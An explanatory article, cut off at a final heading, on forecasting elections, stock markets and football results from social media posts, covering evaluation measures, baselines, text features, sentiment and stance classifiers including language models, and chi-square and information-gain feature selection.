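# Forecasting elections, stock markets and sports results from social media text

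## What is being forecast, and how success is judged

Social media forecasting is the attempt to predict events from what people write online. The field took shape around 2010, when Twitter (renamed X in 2023) gave researchers cheap access to millions of short public posts. Its best-known applications are elections, stock markets and sport. In a typical study, researchers collect posts about a party, company or team and compute numerical features from them, such as volume (how many posts there are) or sentiment (how positive or negative they sound). They then fit a statistical model that links those features to the outcome. Phillips, Dowling and colleagues reviewed 106 such studies across politics, economics, public health and other fields in *Using Social Media to Predict the Future* (2017). Some of the studies made true forecasts, while others made "nowcasts", which are estimates of a present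 state of affairs, such as a president's current approval rating. Nowcasting should be the easier task, so the reviewers treat its results as an upper limit on what forecasts further ahead can achieve.

### The three targets

Election forecasters may try to predict each party's share of the vote, the number of seats it wins, or only the winner. They usually use tweets that name a party or its leader in the weeks or months before the vote. Burnap, Gibson and colleagues (2015), in *140 Characters to Victory?*, for instance, searched for terms such as "Ed Miliband", "Tories" and "UKIP" ahead of that year's British general election. Such searches can return irrelevant tweets. When they checked a sample by hand, only 19.4 per cent of the tweets containing "Greens" concerned the British Green Party, and most of the rest were about the Australian one.

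Studies of financial markets most often try to forecast whether an index such as the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks 30 large American companies, will rise or fall the next day. Others try to forecast the size of the return, the return on individual shares, or volatility, which is how widely prices swing. Some researchers measure the mood of tweets in general, while others use only tweets about finance or posts on investor sites such as Seeking Alpha.

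In sport the target is a win, draw or loss, or the outcome of a bet at the odds on offer. The text usually comes from supporters. Brown, Rambaccussing and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting with Social Media*, used 13.8 million tweets sent during 372 English Premier League football matches, assigning them to clubs by hashtag (#lfc and #ynwa for Liverpool) and by mentions of fan accounts. They argue that a match result is a cleaner target than a share return because betting doesn't change the score, whereas if enough traders believe that tweets move prices, their trading will make it true.

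### The first wave of claims

Several papers from 2010 and 2011 linked tweets to box-office takings, opinion polls, the 2009 German federal election, the stock market and the spread of flu (Gayo-Avello, 2013, *A Meta-Analysis of State-of-the-Art Electoral Prediction From Twitter Data*).

The film study shows why the idea caught on. For *Predicting the Future With Social Media* (2010), Asur and Huberman of HP Labs collected 2.89 million tweets about 24 films released between November 2009 and February 2010. Their main predictor was the tweet rate, the number of tweets per hour that mentioned a film. *Twilight: New Moon* drew about 1,366 tweets an hour in the week before its release and took $142 million in its opening weekend, while *Transylmania* drew fewer than three an hour and took $263,941. Across all 24 films, the average tweet rate alone accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the variation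 in opening takings (adjusted R² of 0.80). Adjusted R² rose to 0.973 when the model used a separate rate for each of the seven days before release, plus the number of cinemas. A similar model built on prices from the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market in films, reached 0.965.

Unlike many of their successors, Asur and Huberman used only tweets sent before the release and compared their model with a serious rival. But they scored the model on the same films they had fitted it to, and with eight inputs and 24 films, a regression can fit a good deal of chance variation. A lead of 0.008 over the exchange is weak evidence that tweets would have predicted the following winter's releases better. Wong, Sen and Chiang soon asked, in *Why Watching Movie Tweets Won't Tell the Whole Story?* (2012), whether people who tweet about films resemble the wider audience, and how far their enthusiasm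 carries over into ratings and ticket sales.

### Why posts might carry information

Most directly, a post may disclose what its writer is about to do. Asur and Huberman hypothesized that people will go to see the films they talk about, and Burnap and colleagues treated positive tweets about a party as voting intentions. On this view, posts resemble unsolicited answers to a poll, and forecasters face the pollsters' familiar problem of who is in the sample. Gayo-Avello (2012), in *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter*, pointed out that political tweeting is voluntary, so the data come only from people who are politically active.

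Posts may also pool scattered knowledge. Brown and colleagues cite Francis Galton's 1907 account of a competition to guess the weight of an ox, the classic case of a crowd whose combined judgement was better than most of its members'. Averaging cancels out individual errors only if people err independently, but social media users read one another's posts. Phillips and colleagues compare them to a network of sensors that can bias each other's readings. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Reddit users' discussions led them to accuse an innocent man. Incentives to be accurate are also weak, since people who tweet a wrong prediction don't lose money as bettors do.

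Much of the stock market work assumes instead that posts reflect people's mood and that mood drives their behaviour. If anxious people sell and calm people buy, the general tone of Twitter could change before prices do, even though hardly anyone posting knows anything about shares. The 2011 study of public mood and the Dow Jones is the best-known example.

The success of a forecast depends heavily on how much the people posting know about the outcome. Phillips and colleagues describe a study that used tweets to predict when football matches would take place, to within eight hours and up to six days ahead. Supporters know when a match is but not who will win it, and an attempt to forecast results at the 2014 World Cup from tweets did no better than chance in the early matches. Elections fall somewhere in between, because voters know at least how they themselves will vote.

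### Why a market price is hard to beat

Where people can trade on an outcome, posts are useful for forecasting only if they contain information that the price lacks. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" what is known. The economist John Cochrane explains in Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* that traders who see a signal of higher future value buy, which bids the price up until it matches the signal. Suppose a share trades at 100 and public tweets indicate that it will be worth 103 tomorrow. Traders who notice will buy today until the price is close to 103, after which the tweets no longer help to predict price changes.

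Fama's formal version writes Φₜ for the information available at time t and r for the return over the next period. The excess return is

zₜ₊₁ = rₜ₊₁ − E(rₜ₊₁ | Φₜ),

the actual return minus the return that investors expect in equilibrium, given that information. In an efficient market the expected value of z, given Φₜ, is zero. No trading rule that uses only Φₜ can then expect to earn more than the normal reward for holding the share. Public tweets belong to Φₜ under what Fama called the semi-strong form of the hypothesis, which covers all obviously public information. The argument concerns the expected return, so it leaves more room for forecasts of volatility. A trader who knows that prices will swing widely tomorrow still does not know which way.

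Fama described the efficient market hypothesis as an extreme one that nobody should expect to be literally true. Brown and colleagues give two reasons why tweets might contain information that prices lack. People with good information may not have the money or the appetite for risk to bet on it, or the information may be spread across a crowd in pieces too small for any one person to trade on. Any such advantage is likely to be short-lived, however. Timmermann and Granger (2002) argue in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting* that a predictable pattern disappears once many investors discover it. A method that worked on last year's prices may therefore fail on this year's even if the original finding was sound.

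The same reasoning applies to betting odds. It does not apply to opinion polls, because nobody earns a profit by correcting a poll.

### Correlation, test and forecast

Researchers in this field use the word "prediction" for exercises of very different strength. The weakest is a correlation found after the event, when the researcher already knows the result and looks for some measure of the posts that fits it. The researcher can choose the collection dates, search terms, list of parties and sentiment method, and so can settle on a flattering combination without intending to cheat. In his 2012 survey, Gayo-Avello found no paper that had predicted a future election. All of them claimed that a prediction could have been made.

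An out-of-sample test is more demanding because the researcher scores the model on events that played no part in building or tuning it. According to the textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, the errors a model makes on its training data are not a reliable guide to the errors it will make on new data. The chapter suggests holding back about a fifth of the sample. With posts, the held-back events should also come later than the rest. If a researcher splits tweets at random, some that celebrate a victory can end up in the training data for the match being forecast. This is called leakage, and it means the model has information that a real forecaster would not have had.

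The most convincing evidence is a forecast that its authors publish before the event, since by then it is too late to adjust anything.

*Multi-cycle forecasting of Congressional elections with social media* (Huberty, 2013) tested the same method out of sample and then on a future election. Huberty trained a model on word pairs in tweets that named candidates for the US House of Representatives in 2010. In an out-of-sample test on that year's races, the model predicted the result correctly in 86 per cent of Democratic-held seats. Simply predicting that the sitting party would win would have been right in 69 per cent. For 2012, Huberty released the code and published daily forecasts before the vote. The model was right in 85 per cent of Democratic-held seats, but the simple rule was right in 90 per cent. The most influential phrases were signs of incumbency, such as "congressman" beside a candidate's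 name, and issues of the day, such as health care reform. The signs of incumbency were still useful in 2012, but the issues had changed. *Can we vote with our tweet?* (Huberty, 2015) concluded that every known social media method had failed when used to forecast an election that had not yet happened.

### Measuring the error

For yes-or-no targets, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of predictions that were right. A model that correctly predicts the market's direction on 55 days out of 100 has an accuracy of 55 per cent. Accuracy ignores margins, and in elections it depends on whether one counts the national result or individual states. Gayo-Avello applied simple Twitter methods to the 2008 US presidential election and got the right winner, Barack Obama, but the same forecast wrongly had him carrying Texas.

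For quantities such as vote shares, researchers average the misses. If eᵢ is the gap between forecast and result for party i, and there are k parties, then

mean absolute error (MAE) = (|e₁| + … + |eₖ|) / k

root mean squared error (RMSE) = √((e₁² + … + eₖ²) / k)

Squaring the errors gives large misses extra weight, so the RMSE is never smaller than the MAE, and the gap between them widens when one or two forecasts are badly wrong.

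In a paper dated 6 May 2015, the day before Britain voted, Burnap and colleagues forecast 306 seats for Labour and 285 for the Conservatives. Labour won 232 and the Conservatives 330. The table compares the vote shares they forecast for the five largest parties with the actual shares, in percentage points. It does the same for a forecast that repeats each party's share from the previous election, in 2010.

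| Party | Twitter forecast | Result | Miss | 2010 share | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 29.3 | 36.9 | 7.6 | 36.1 | 0.8 |
| Labour | 28.3 | 30.4 | 2.1 | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| UKIP | 23.8 | 12.6 | 11.2 | 3.1 | 9.5 |
| Liberal Democrat | 4.4 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 23.0 | 15.1 |
| SNP | 9.2 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| **MAE** | | | **5.8** | | **6.0** |
| **RMSE** | | | **6.6** | | **8.1** |

For the Twitter forecast, the five misses add up to 28.9, which gives an MAE of 5.8 points. The squared misses average 44.0, which gives an RMSE of 6.6. Using nearly 14 million tweets therefore gave an MAE about 0.2 points lower than reusing the five-year-old results. The improvement in RMSE is larger, because a forecast that reuses the 2010 results misses the Liberal Democrat collapse entirely.

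MAEs are of little use for comparing forecasts of different elections. Among the races that Gayo-Avello compared, a Twitter count for the 2010 Senate contest in Kentucky predicted the right winner with an MAE of 39.6 points, while a sentiment method in California predicted the wrong one with an MAE of 6.3. The MAE also depends on the number of parties, because adding several tiny parties, each with a tiny error, lowers the average without improving the forecast of anything important.

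### Baselines and luck

The 2010 column in the table is a baseline, a simple or established forecast that a new method has to beat. In *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong (2001) treats comparison with reasonable alternatives as central to any evaluation, and advises forecasters to fix their criteria beforehand. Chance is rarely a reasonable alternative. Incumbents in American congressional elections win about nine times in ten, so a method that calls 80 per cent of those races correctly does worse than predicting that every incumbent will win. When Gayo-Avello used the previous result as the baseline for vote shares, tweet counts beat it in three sets of elections and lost to it in three others.

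For anything that changes slowly, the baseline is the last known value. Phillips and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Brendan O'Connor and others that forecast the next month's reading of an American consumer confidence index. Forecasts from Twitter sentiment had a correlation of 0.78 with the actual figures, compared with 0.80 for forecasts from the index's own past values. Combining the two gave a correlation of 0.81, only 0.01 higher than using past values alone.

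In a rising stock market, predicting "up" every day will be right more than half the time, so a model has to beat that rate, and a trading strategy also has to cover its costs. In sport, the natural baseline is the betting price. Decimal odds of 2.50 imply a chance of roughly 40 per cent, and a model should be judged only on how much it improves on that estimate. Brown and colleagues call this a high bar, since earlier research had found that betting and prediction markets were more accurate than tipsters, polls and experts.

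Even a method that beats its baseline may have been lucky. If a model is right in a proportion p of n independent cases, the standard error of that proportion is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error for 55 correct calls out of 100 is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100) = 0.0497, or about 5 percentage points. San José State University's *Inference for a Proportion* uses the same numbers for a candidate with 55 per cent support in a poll of 100 voters, with a margin of two standard errors either side, which gives a range of 45 to 65 per cent. A score of 55 is therefore compatible with no skill. Someone tossing a fair coin 100 times would get 55 or more heads about 18 per cent of the time. A forecaster would need around 400 cases for a score of 55 per cent to be two standard errors above 50.

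For Huberty's seats, the formula gives a standard error of about 2.5 points for the 2010 test and 2.8 for the 2012 forecasts. The 17-point lead over incumbency in 2010 was far too large to be luck of this kind. The 5-point deficit in 2012 is less clear: the model had lost its lead, but this is not strong evidence that it was truly worse than the simple rule.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent and that the researcher tried only one model. House races on the same day share a national swing, so they provide less information than the same number of independent cases would, and a researcher who tests enough features will eventually find one that scores 55 by chance. The number of cases also differs greatly between the three fields. A Premier League season has 380 matches and a stock exchange opens on about 250 days a year, but a country may hold only one national election every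 four or five years.

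## Turning posts into numbers

A forecasting model needs a row of numbers for each event, whether that is a match, a trading day or an election. Getting from posts to such a row takes a series of choices, and many of them can change the forecast. Suppose a researcher has these five invented tweets from the week before Everton play Southampton:

| | Tweet |
|---|---|
| A | Good win, good team #EFC |
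| B | Not good, team looks tired #EFC |
| C | Team looks good, winning this #EFC |
| D | Saints looking good for Sunday #Saints |
| E | Who wins this one? #EFC #SaintsFC |

### Collecting and filtering

Most researchers collect posts by keyword or hashtag. Kampakis and Adamides (2014), in *Using Twitter to predict football outcomes*, listed hashtags for each of the 20 Premier League clubs (#efc and #toffees for Everton, for example) and gathered almost two million tweets between March and May 2014. They discarded any tweet with hashtags for more than one club, because they wanted comments made from one side's point of view. This rule would exclude Tweet E. Tweet D is ambiguous because Southampton share their nickname, the Saints, with an American football team in New Orleans. Tottenham Hotspur likewise share the name Spurs with a basketball team in San Antonio. Kampakis and Adamides dropped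 tweets affected by these shared names.

This also loses genuine posts, since D may well come from a Southampton supporter. Sinha, Dyer and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting the NFL Using Twitter*, used a narrower filter for American football. They had assigned the hashtag #giants to the New York Giants, but noticed that many tweets with it also carried #kyojin and were about a Japanese baseball team called the Giants. They therefore removed tweets containing Japanese characters. That would not have caught English tweets about the San Francisco Giants, another baseball team, who played in the World Series during two of the three seasons studied.

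The researcher also has to choose a time window. Sinha and colleagues used tweets sent from 12 hours after the start of a team's previous game until one hour before its next one. Ending the window before the game guards against leakage, in which information about the result gets into the data used to predict it.

### Words and word pairs

The researcher now tokenises the remaining tweets, A, B and C, by splitting their text into units called tokens, usually words. A tokeniser designed for newspapers may discard emoticons and emojis along with the punctuation. *FinMoji* (Mahrous, Schneider and Di Pietro, 2026), a study of the investor site StockTwits, treated each run of letters or digits as one token and every other visible character as its own token. This rule keeps emojis but also splits "don't" into three tokens.

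Many researchers then stem the words, cutting off their endings so that related forms share a column. The Porter stemmer, which Kampakis and Adamides used, turns "looks" into "look" and "winning" into "win", though it leaves "won" alone. They also kept only certain parts of speech, such as nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, a filter that removes "this" from tweet C and the hashtags from all three. In the resulting bag-of-words, each tweet is a row and each unigram or bigram is a column:

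| Tweet | good | win | team | not | look | tire | not good | good team | look good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table leaves out four more bigrams, such as "team look". All three tweets contain "good", so that column does little to distinguish the gloomy tweet from the cheerful ones. The bigram "not good" does distinguish them. But bigrams also introduce errors. Tweet B gets a 1 for "good team" only because the tokeniser dropped the comma.

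Bigrams, or ordered pairs of words, also need many more columns than single words. Six words can form 36 ordered pairs, and the number grows with the square of the vocabulary. Mahrous and colleagues found about 227,000 different words in 528,000 StockTwits posts, enough for more than 50 billion possible pairs. Only a tiny fraction of those pairs ever occur, and most of those are rare. Kampakis and Adamides had eight to ten matches per club, or 80 to 100 in all, so a model with thousands of columns could have fitted the results by chance. They used chi-square scores and information gain to cut the list to at most 35 unigrams or bigrams for each side.

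Cleaning the text can reduce accuracy too. Mahrous and colleagues describe an earlier StockTwits study by Thomas Renault, who classified posts more accurately when he included bigrams, punctuation and emojis. Neither stemming nor deleting "stop words", the common words that standard lists treat as carrying little meaning, helped. The stop-word list that Renault tested, from the NLTK software package, includes "not", "up" and "down", which can be important in a post about a share price.

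To forecast a match, the researcher adds up the rows for each team. Everton's three tweets become a single row with 4 for "good", 2 for "win", 3 for "team" and so on. Kampakis and Adamides, like Sinha and colleagues, kept separate columns for home and away teams, so "tire" can count against the home side when it appears in that team's tweets and in its favour when it appears in the away team's.

### Weighting the counts

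Raw counts depend heavily on how popular a team is. Kampakis and Adamides collected 426,457 tweets about Liverpool and 15,530 about Fulham, so almost any word would occur more often for Liverpool. The simplest remedy is to record only whether a word is present (1) or absent (0), but this treats a word that one supporter used in the same way as a word that thousands used. Sinha and colleagues used a compromise:

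weight = log(1 + count).

With natural logarithms, a word that occurs 100 times gets a weight of 4.6 and a word that occurs 1,000 times gets 6.9, so a tenfold difference in use becomes a 1.5-fold difference in weight. A word that never occurs gets a weight of log 1, which is zero. The researchers also ignored words that appeared in fewer than 0.1 per cent of the tweets about a game.

Another common weighting, tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency), favours words that few posts contain. Mahrous and colleagues used this version:

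tf-idf = (occurrences of the word in the post / all words in the post) × log(1 + N / n),

where N is the number of posts and n is the number that contain the word. Tweet B has five tokens after cleaning. "Tire" occurs in no other tweet, so its weight in B is 1/5 × log(1 + 3/1) = 0.28. "Team" occurs in all three tweets, so its weight in B is 1/5 × log(1 + 3/3) = 0.14. But rarity is not relevance. A misspelling that only one person ever made gets the largest possible boost, and nothing in the formula depends on who won the match.

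### Volume and its changes

Volume features ignore the words altogether. Election researchers often divide a party's volume by the total for all parties, which gives its share of mentions. Comparisons over time are harder because the platform itself may be growing. Sinha and colleagues had 185,709 weekly tweets for the 2010 season and just over a million for 2012, although the number of games had not changed. They therefore measured the change since a team's previous game:

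rate = sign(v₁ − v₀) × ⌊|v₁ − v₀| / Δ⌋,

where v₀ is the earlier volume, v₁ is the current one, Δ is the size of a step, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. They capped the result at 2 in either direction. With steps of 500 tweets, a team that goes from 2,000 to 3,100 scores 2, while a team that doubles from 300 to 600 scores 0. Fixed steps therefore make it hard for a small team to register at all. In a second version the step was a percentage of the earlier volume, and with steps of 20 per cent both of these teams would score 2.

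A jump in the number of posts can reflect good or bad news. Supporters tweet more after a big win, but also after an injury to a star player.

### Sentiment from word lists

Brown and colleagues scored the tone of tweets about football teams, because supporters tweet to complain as well as to express confidence. They had considered counting any tweet that tagged one team and not its opponent as a sign of confidence in that team. To measure tone, they used a word list that Finn Årup Nielsen published in 2011 for short social media posts. Most words on the list score +2 or −2, and obscenities can score −4 or −5. A tweet's score is the sum of its words' scores, and a team's tone in any second is the sum of its tweets' scores.

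Their examples come from Liverpool's match against Chelsea in April 2014, when the Liverpool captain, Steven Gerrard, slipped and let Chelsea's Demba Ba through to score.

| Tweet | Score |
|---|---|
| "Hahahahahaha yes demba ! Chin up liverpool #CFC" | +1 |
| "WTF #YNWA" | −4 |
| An obscene insult to Gerrard, tagged #lfc | −9 |
| "Captain fantastic and all that... #LFC" | +4 |

The last tweet is sarcastic, but the word "fantastic" gives it a higher score than the tweet from the Chelsea supporter, who is genuinely delighted. Random scoring errors would matter little in a sum over many tweets, but people are most likely to be sarcastic about a captain just after he has made a serious mistake, which is also when the tone of the tweets should be most informative.

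General word lists also misjudge specialist vocabulary. They may count "liability" as negative, for example, even though it is a routine term in company accounts. Brown and colleagues still chose not to compile a football list, because their choice of words might have biased the results towards what they expected. They argue that a list is useful if the tone it measures adds information beyond what betting prices already contain, and in their data it did.

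Negation also causes errors. A list that scores "good" as +2 and "tired" as −2 would rate tweet B as neutral. VADER, a widely used list for social media, therefore includes rules about neighbouring words. *Stay Tuned* (Griswold, Robbins and Pollard, 2025) illustrates such a rule with "very", which might multiply the next word's value by 1.15, so that "good" at 0.7 becomes "very good" at 0.805.

### Classifiers trained on labelled posts

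Instead of taking word scores from a list, a researcher can estimate them from posts that already have labels. Logistic regression, a common method, computes

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ)),

where the x's are features, such as word counts, and b and the w's are the values that best fit the labelled posts. A word with a positive w raises the probability that a post is positive.

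The labels can come from readers, from the users themselves or from events. Sinha and colleagues took tweets sent after NFL games and labelled them by whether the team had won or lost. They trained a classifier on earlier weeks and tested it on the following week, where it was right 67 per cent of the time. Most of the influential words were obvious, such as "win" and "lost". But "refs", which a general word list would probably not score, was a sign of defeat in tweets about the away team, presumably because supporters say more about referees after losing.

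StockTwits lets users mark their own posts as bullish (they expect the price to rise) or bearish (they expect it to fall). Mahrous and colleagues had 1.7 million marked posts that contained emojis, and 85 per cent were bullish, so they discarded bullish posts until the two groups were equal. Labelling every post bullish then scores no better than chance, but a classifier trained on equal groups will tend to label too many posts bearish when it is used on the real mixture.

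### Embeddings and language models

A bag-of-words model has separate, unrelated columns for "win" and "victory". An embedding represents each word by a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, which a model learns from large amounts of text so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. In transformer models such as BERT, a word's numbers also depend on the words around it, so "good" gets different numbers after "not" than after "looks". Researchers usually start with a model that has already learned to guess missing words, then fine-tune it by training it further on their own labelled posts.

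Mahrous and colleagues compared logistic regression on tf-idf features with a fine-tuned transformer, Twitter-RoBERTa, whose earlier training included about 124 million tweets. The table gives F1 scores, calculated as 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision (the share of posts given a label that were labelled correctly) and R is recall (the share of posts that should have a label that were given it). Guessing would score about 0.5 here.

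| Input | Logistic regression | Twitter-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Emojis only | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Text and emojis | 0.82 | 0.88 |

Keeping the emojis improved the logistic regression results nearly as much as switching to the transformer did. But both methods might do worse on next year's posts, because slang changes and the test posts were a random sample from the same years as the training posts. They might also do worse on another site. Mahrous and colleagues cite a study in which classifiers trained on financial tweets performed poorly on StockTwits.

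Generative language models such as GPT-4o can label posts from a description of the task in a prompt, without any labelled examples. This is called zero-shot classification. *Fine-tuning of lightweight large language models for sentiment classification* (2025) found that even small generative models, with little or no training on the task, could outperform FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text. Researchers can also ask a model for something that no word list covers, such as whether the writer intends to vote, and some election researchers have a model fill in a whole survey for each user.

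In politics the most useful label is often stance, the writer's position on a particular target. "So glad Smith lost the debate" is positive in sentiment, but its stance is against Smith. Griswold and colleagues had two people score the stance of tweets about Joe Biden and Donald Trump from around the 2020 election, then compared six automatic methods with the human scores. GPT-4o did best, with a correlation of 0.78. For tweets that named only Biden, the best result from a word list or a smaller transformer was 0.54. When tweets named both men, VADER's correlation with the human scores for Biden was −0.1, statistically indistinguishable from zero. VADER gives each tweet a single score, so it can't separate praise for one candidate from criticism of the other. GPT-4o improved after fine-tuning on 200 hand-scored tweets for each candidate.

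Language models have a smaller lead over classifiers trained for the task. *Ideological Stance Detection in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared methods on Bangladeshi posts about public and private universities. A support vector machine, a type of classifier from the 1990s, was right 89.3 per cent of the time. The best of five zero-shot language models, Llama 4 Maverick, reached 93.3 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 88.5. A support vector machine also did well in a 2016 stance-detection competition, where the organisers' own beat every entrant, according to *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026).

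Inferring which side a person is on is harder when their posts may not be about politics. Törnberg (2024), in *Large language models outperform expert coders and supervised classifiers*, found that GPT-4 could identify a politician's party from a single post more accurately than trained classifiers or human coders in all 11 countries studied. Ordinary users are less openly partisan. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked GPT-4o whether the writers of debate arguments and Reddit comments were Republicans or Democrats. For single texts, its F1 was 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, against 0.612 and 0.579 for the best conventional classifiers. Combining several texts by the same person improved the results much more. For Reddit texts on non-political subjects, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.606 for a single text to 0.799 for a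 majority vote among the texts on which it had reported the most confidence.

A user's earlier posts can also help with sarcasm, because a reader who knows that the writer supports Liverpool can tell whether "Captain fantastic" is sarcastic. In *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse*, Sucu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave language models a summary of each user's past posts on a political forum, and accuracy rose to as much as 74 per cent.

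Accuracy can make a method look better than it is when one label is much more common than the others. In *PolitiSky24* (2025), a dataset of posts about Trump and Kamala Harris on the social network Bluesky, the best language model was right 81.2 per cent of the time. But its macro F1, which gives the labels "favor", "against" and "neither" equal weight however rare they are, was only 0.66 for Trump and 0.73 for Harris.

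Results also vary widely by task. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, tested nine recent models on 34 political labelling tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best average F1, 0.668, but eight of the nine models came first on at least one task. Hilbig advises researchers to test candidate models on 100 to 300 of their own hand-labelled cases before choosing. The best model that ran on a laptop averaged 0.648, and a local copy lets a researcher keep the exact version for later replication.

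Language models carry a risk of leakage that a fixed word list does not. A model trained after an election may have the result in its training data, which could affect how it labels tweets posted before the vote.

### Better labels and better forecasts

A method that labels posts more accurately will not necessarily forecast events any better. Suppose that a share p of a day's posts are truly positive, and that a classifier labels each post correctly with probability a, whatever its tone. On average, the share of posts labelled positive will be

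ap + (1 − a)(1 − p) = (1 − a) + (2a − 1)p.

If the true share rises from 50 to 60 per cent, the measured share rises from 50 to 55.2 per cent when the classifier's accuracy, a, is 0.76, and from 50 to 56.8 per cent when a is 0.84. The measured rise is smaller with the weaker classifier, but a regression of later prices on measured sentiment can compensate with a larger coefficient. With thousands of posts a day, the two classifiers should therefore give almost the same forecast.

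Accurate labels matter more when there are few posts, or when a researcher calculates vote shares directly from the labels without a regression to correct them. They also matter when the error rate changes with events, as it probably did after Gerrard's slip. Even perfect labels can't give a forecast information that the people posting don't have.

*LLM-Based vs. Lexicon-Based Sentiment Signals for Tail-Risk Detection in Meme Stocks* (Kilian and Kleffmann, 2026) compared VADER with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on 623,360 Reddit posts and comments about GameStop, AMC and Nokia shares. The language model gave each entry separate scores for sentiment, bullishness, sarcasm and relevance. Separate scores suit the forum because a user who is angry at short sellers (traders who bet on a fall) may well be about to buy.

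Kilian and Kleffmann then checked whether each day's average score could separate rises from falls on the next trading day. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen rising day has a higher score than a randomly chosen falling day, so guessing gives 0.5. VADER's AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.57, depending on the stock and on whether popular posts counted for more. The AUC was 0.46 to 0.52 for the language model's bullishness scores and 0.51 to 0.53 for an index that combined all four of its scores. They did not check the labels against human readers, so it is unclear how much more accurate the language model was. They also included posts from after the market had closed, which should have made forecasting easier.

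In *Predicting stock prices with ChatGPT-annotated Reddit sentiment*, Kmak, Chmurzyński and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to label Reddit posts, then fine-tuned a financial transformer on 10,525 examples to handle slang and emojis. Between January and March 2021, the original model's sentiment scores had a correlation of 0.23 with GameStop's share price, compared with 0.05 after fine-tuning. The daily number of comments, which can be counted without reading the posts, had a correlation of 0.52, partly because price swings prompt people to comment.

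## Choosing which words to keep

A researcher who forecasts football from tweets may have 80 matches and 10,000 different bigrams. A simple linear model needs only 80 bigrams with sufficiently different counts across the matches to fit any 80 results, even random ones. Its forecast for the 81st match would then be no better than a guess. Researchers therefore use feature selection, keeping only the words or bigrams that seem most related to the outcome.

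Stanford NLP's *Feature selection*, part of an online textbook, uses the rare word "arachnocentric" to show how a classifier can overfit, which means learning a coincidence in the training data as if it were a rule. If every training document that contains the word happens to be about China, the classifier will treat it as a sign of China and mislabel later documents about spiders. A football classifier could likewise learn to predict home wins from a joke about the weather that happened to circulate before three of them.

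Selection can help even when documents are plentiful. Stanford NLP's *Mutual information* describes a test on about 800,000 Reuters news reports with 132,776 different terms. Keeping only the best 10 to 100 terms raised F1 by about 0.1 for one version of naive Bayes, a classifier that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence, and by more than 0.2 for another. Yang and Pedersen (1997), in *A Comparative Study on Feature Selection in Text Categorization*, also used Reuters reports and improved accuracy by discarding up to 98 per cent of the distinct words. But sorting news by topic is easier than forecasting, because a report on the poultry trade will almost certainly mention poultry, while posts written before a home win need not contain any particular word.

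### Chi-square

Suppose home teams won 40 of the 80 matches. A bigram appeared in tweets about the home team before 20 of those wins, and before 8 of the other 40 matches.

| | Home win | Other result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram present | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Bigram absent | 20 | 32 | 52 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 80 |

If the bigram had nothing to do with the result, each cell should contain about (row total × column total) / 80 matches. That gives expected counts of 14 and 14 in the top row and 26 and 26 in the second. The chi-square score adds up the squared gaps between the observed counts, O, and the expected counts, E, after dividing each by its expected count:

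χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E = 36/14 + 36/14 + 36/26 + 36/26 = 7.91.

Stanford NLP's *χ2 Feature selection* shows that an unrelated word would score above 7.88 only 0.5 per cent of the time. The p-value for 7.91, which is the probability of a score at least that high if the word and the result are independent, is just under 0.005. The researcher scores every bigram this way and keeps the few with the highest scores. The score ignores direction, so a bigram that preceded 8 wins and 20 other results would also get 7.91. The model later determines whether each bigram counts for or against the home team.

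### Information gain

Information gain measures how much the bigram reduces uncertainty about the result. For an event with possible outcomes of probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

With 40 wins in 80 matches, H is exactly 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. When the bigram is present, the home team wins 20 times out of 28 and H is 0.863. When it is absent, the home team wins 20 times out of 52 and H is 0.961. The gain is the original uncertainty minus the weighted average of what remains:

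1 − (28/80 × 0.863 + 52/80 × 0.961) = 0.073 bits.

Knowing whether the bigram is present thus removes about 7 per cent of the uncertainty.

The two scores look unrelated but are close relatives. Moore, in *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events*, shows that multiplying the gain by 2N, where N is the number of cases, produces another standard test statistic, G². (The gain has to be in natural units, which adds a factor of ln 2 when it is in bits.) In the example,

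G² = 2N ln 2 × gain = 2 × 80 × 0.693 × 0.0731 = 8.1,

which is close to the chi-square score of 7.9. The reason is that G² also equals 2Σ O ln(O/E). If one writes each O as E + d and expands the logarithm, the leading term is Σ d²/E, which is chi-square. The remaining terms are small as long as each gap d is small compared with its expected count. Since 2N ln 2 is the same for every word, ranking words by information gain gives the same order as ranking them by G², and for common words nearly the same order as chi-square. Yang and Pedersen found a strong correlation between the two scores, and both did better than the other methods they tried.

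Many researchers call information gain "mutual information", but Yang and Pedersen use that name for a different score, based only on how often a word and an outcome occur together compared with how often they would if they were unrelated. For the bigram in the table, this score is log₂(20/14) = 0.51. A bigram seen before only three matches, all home wins, scores log₂(3/1.5) = 1, nearly twice as much on far less evidence. This bias towards rare terms is one reason the score did poorly in Yang and Pedersen's tests.

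### Where rare words cause trouble

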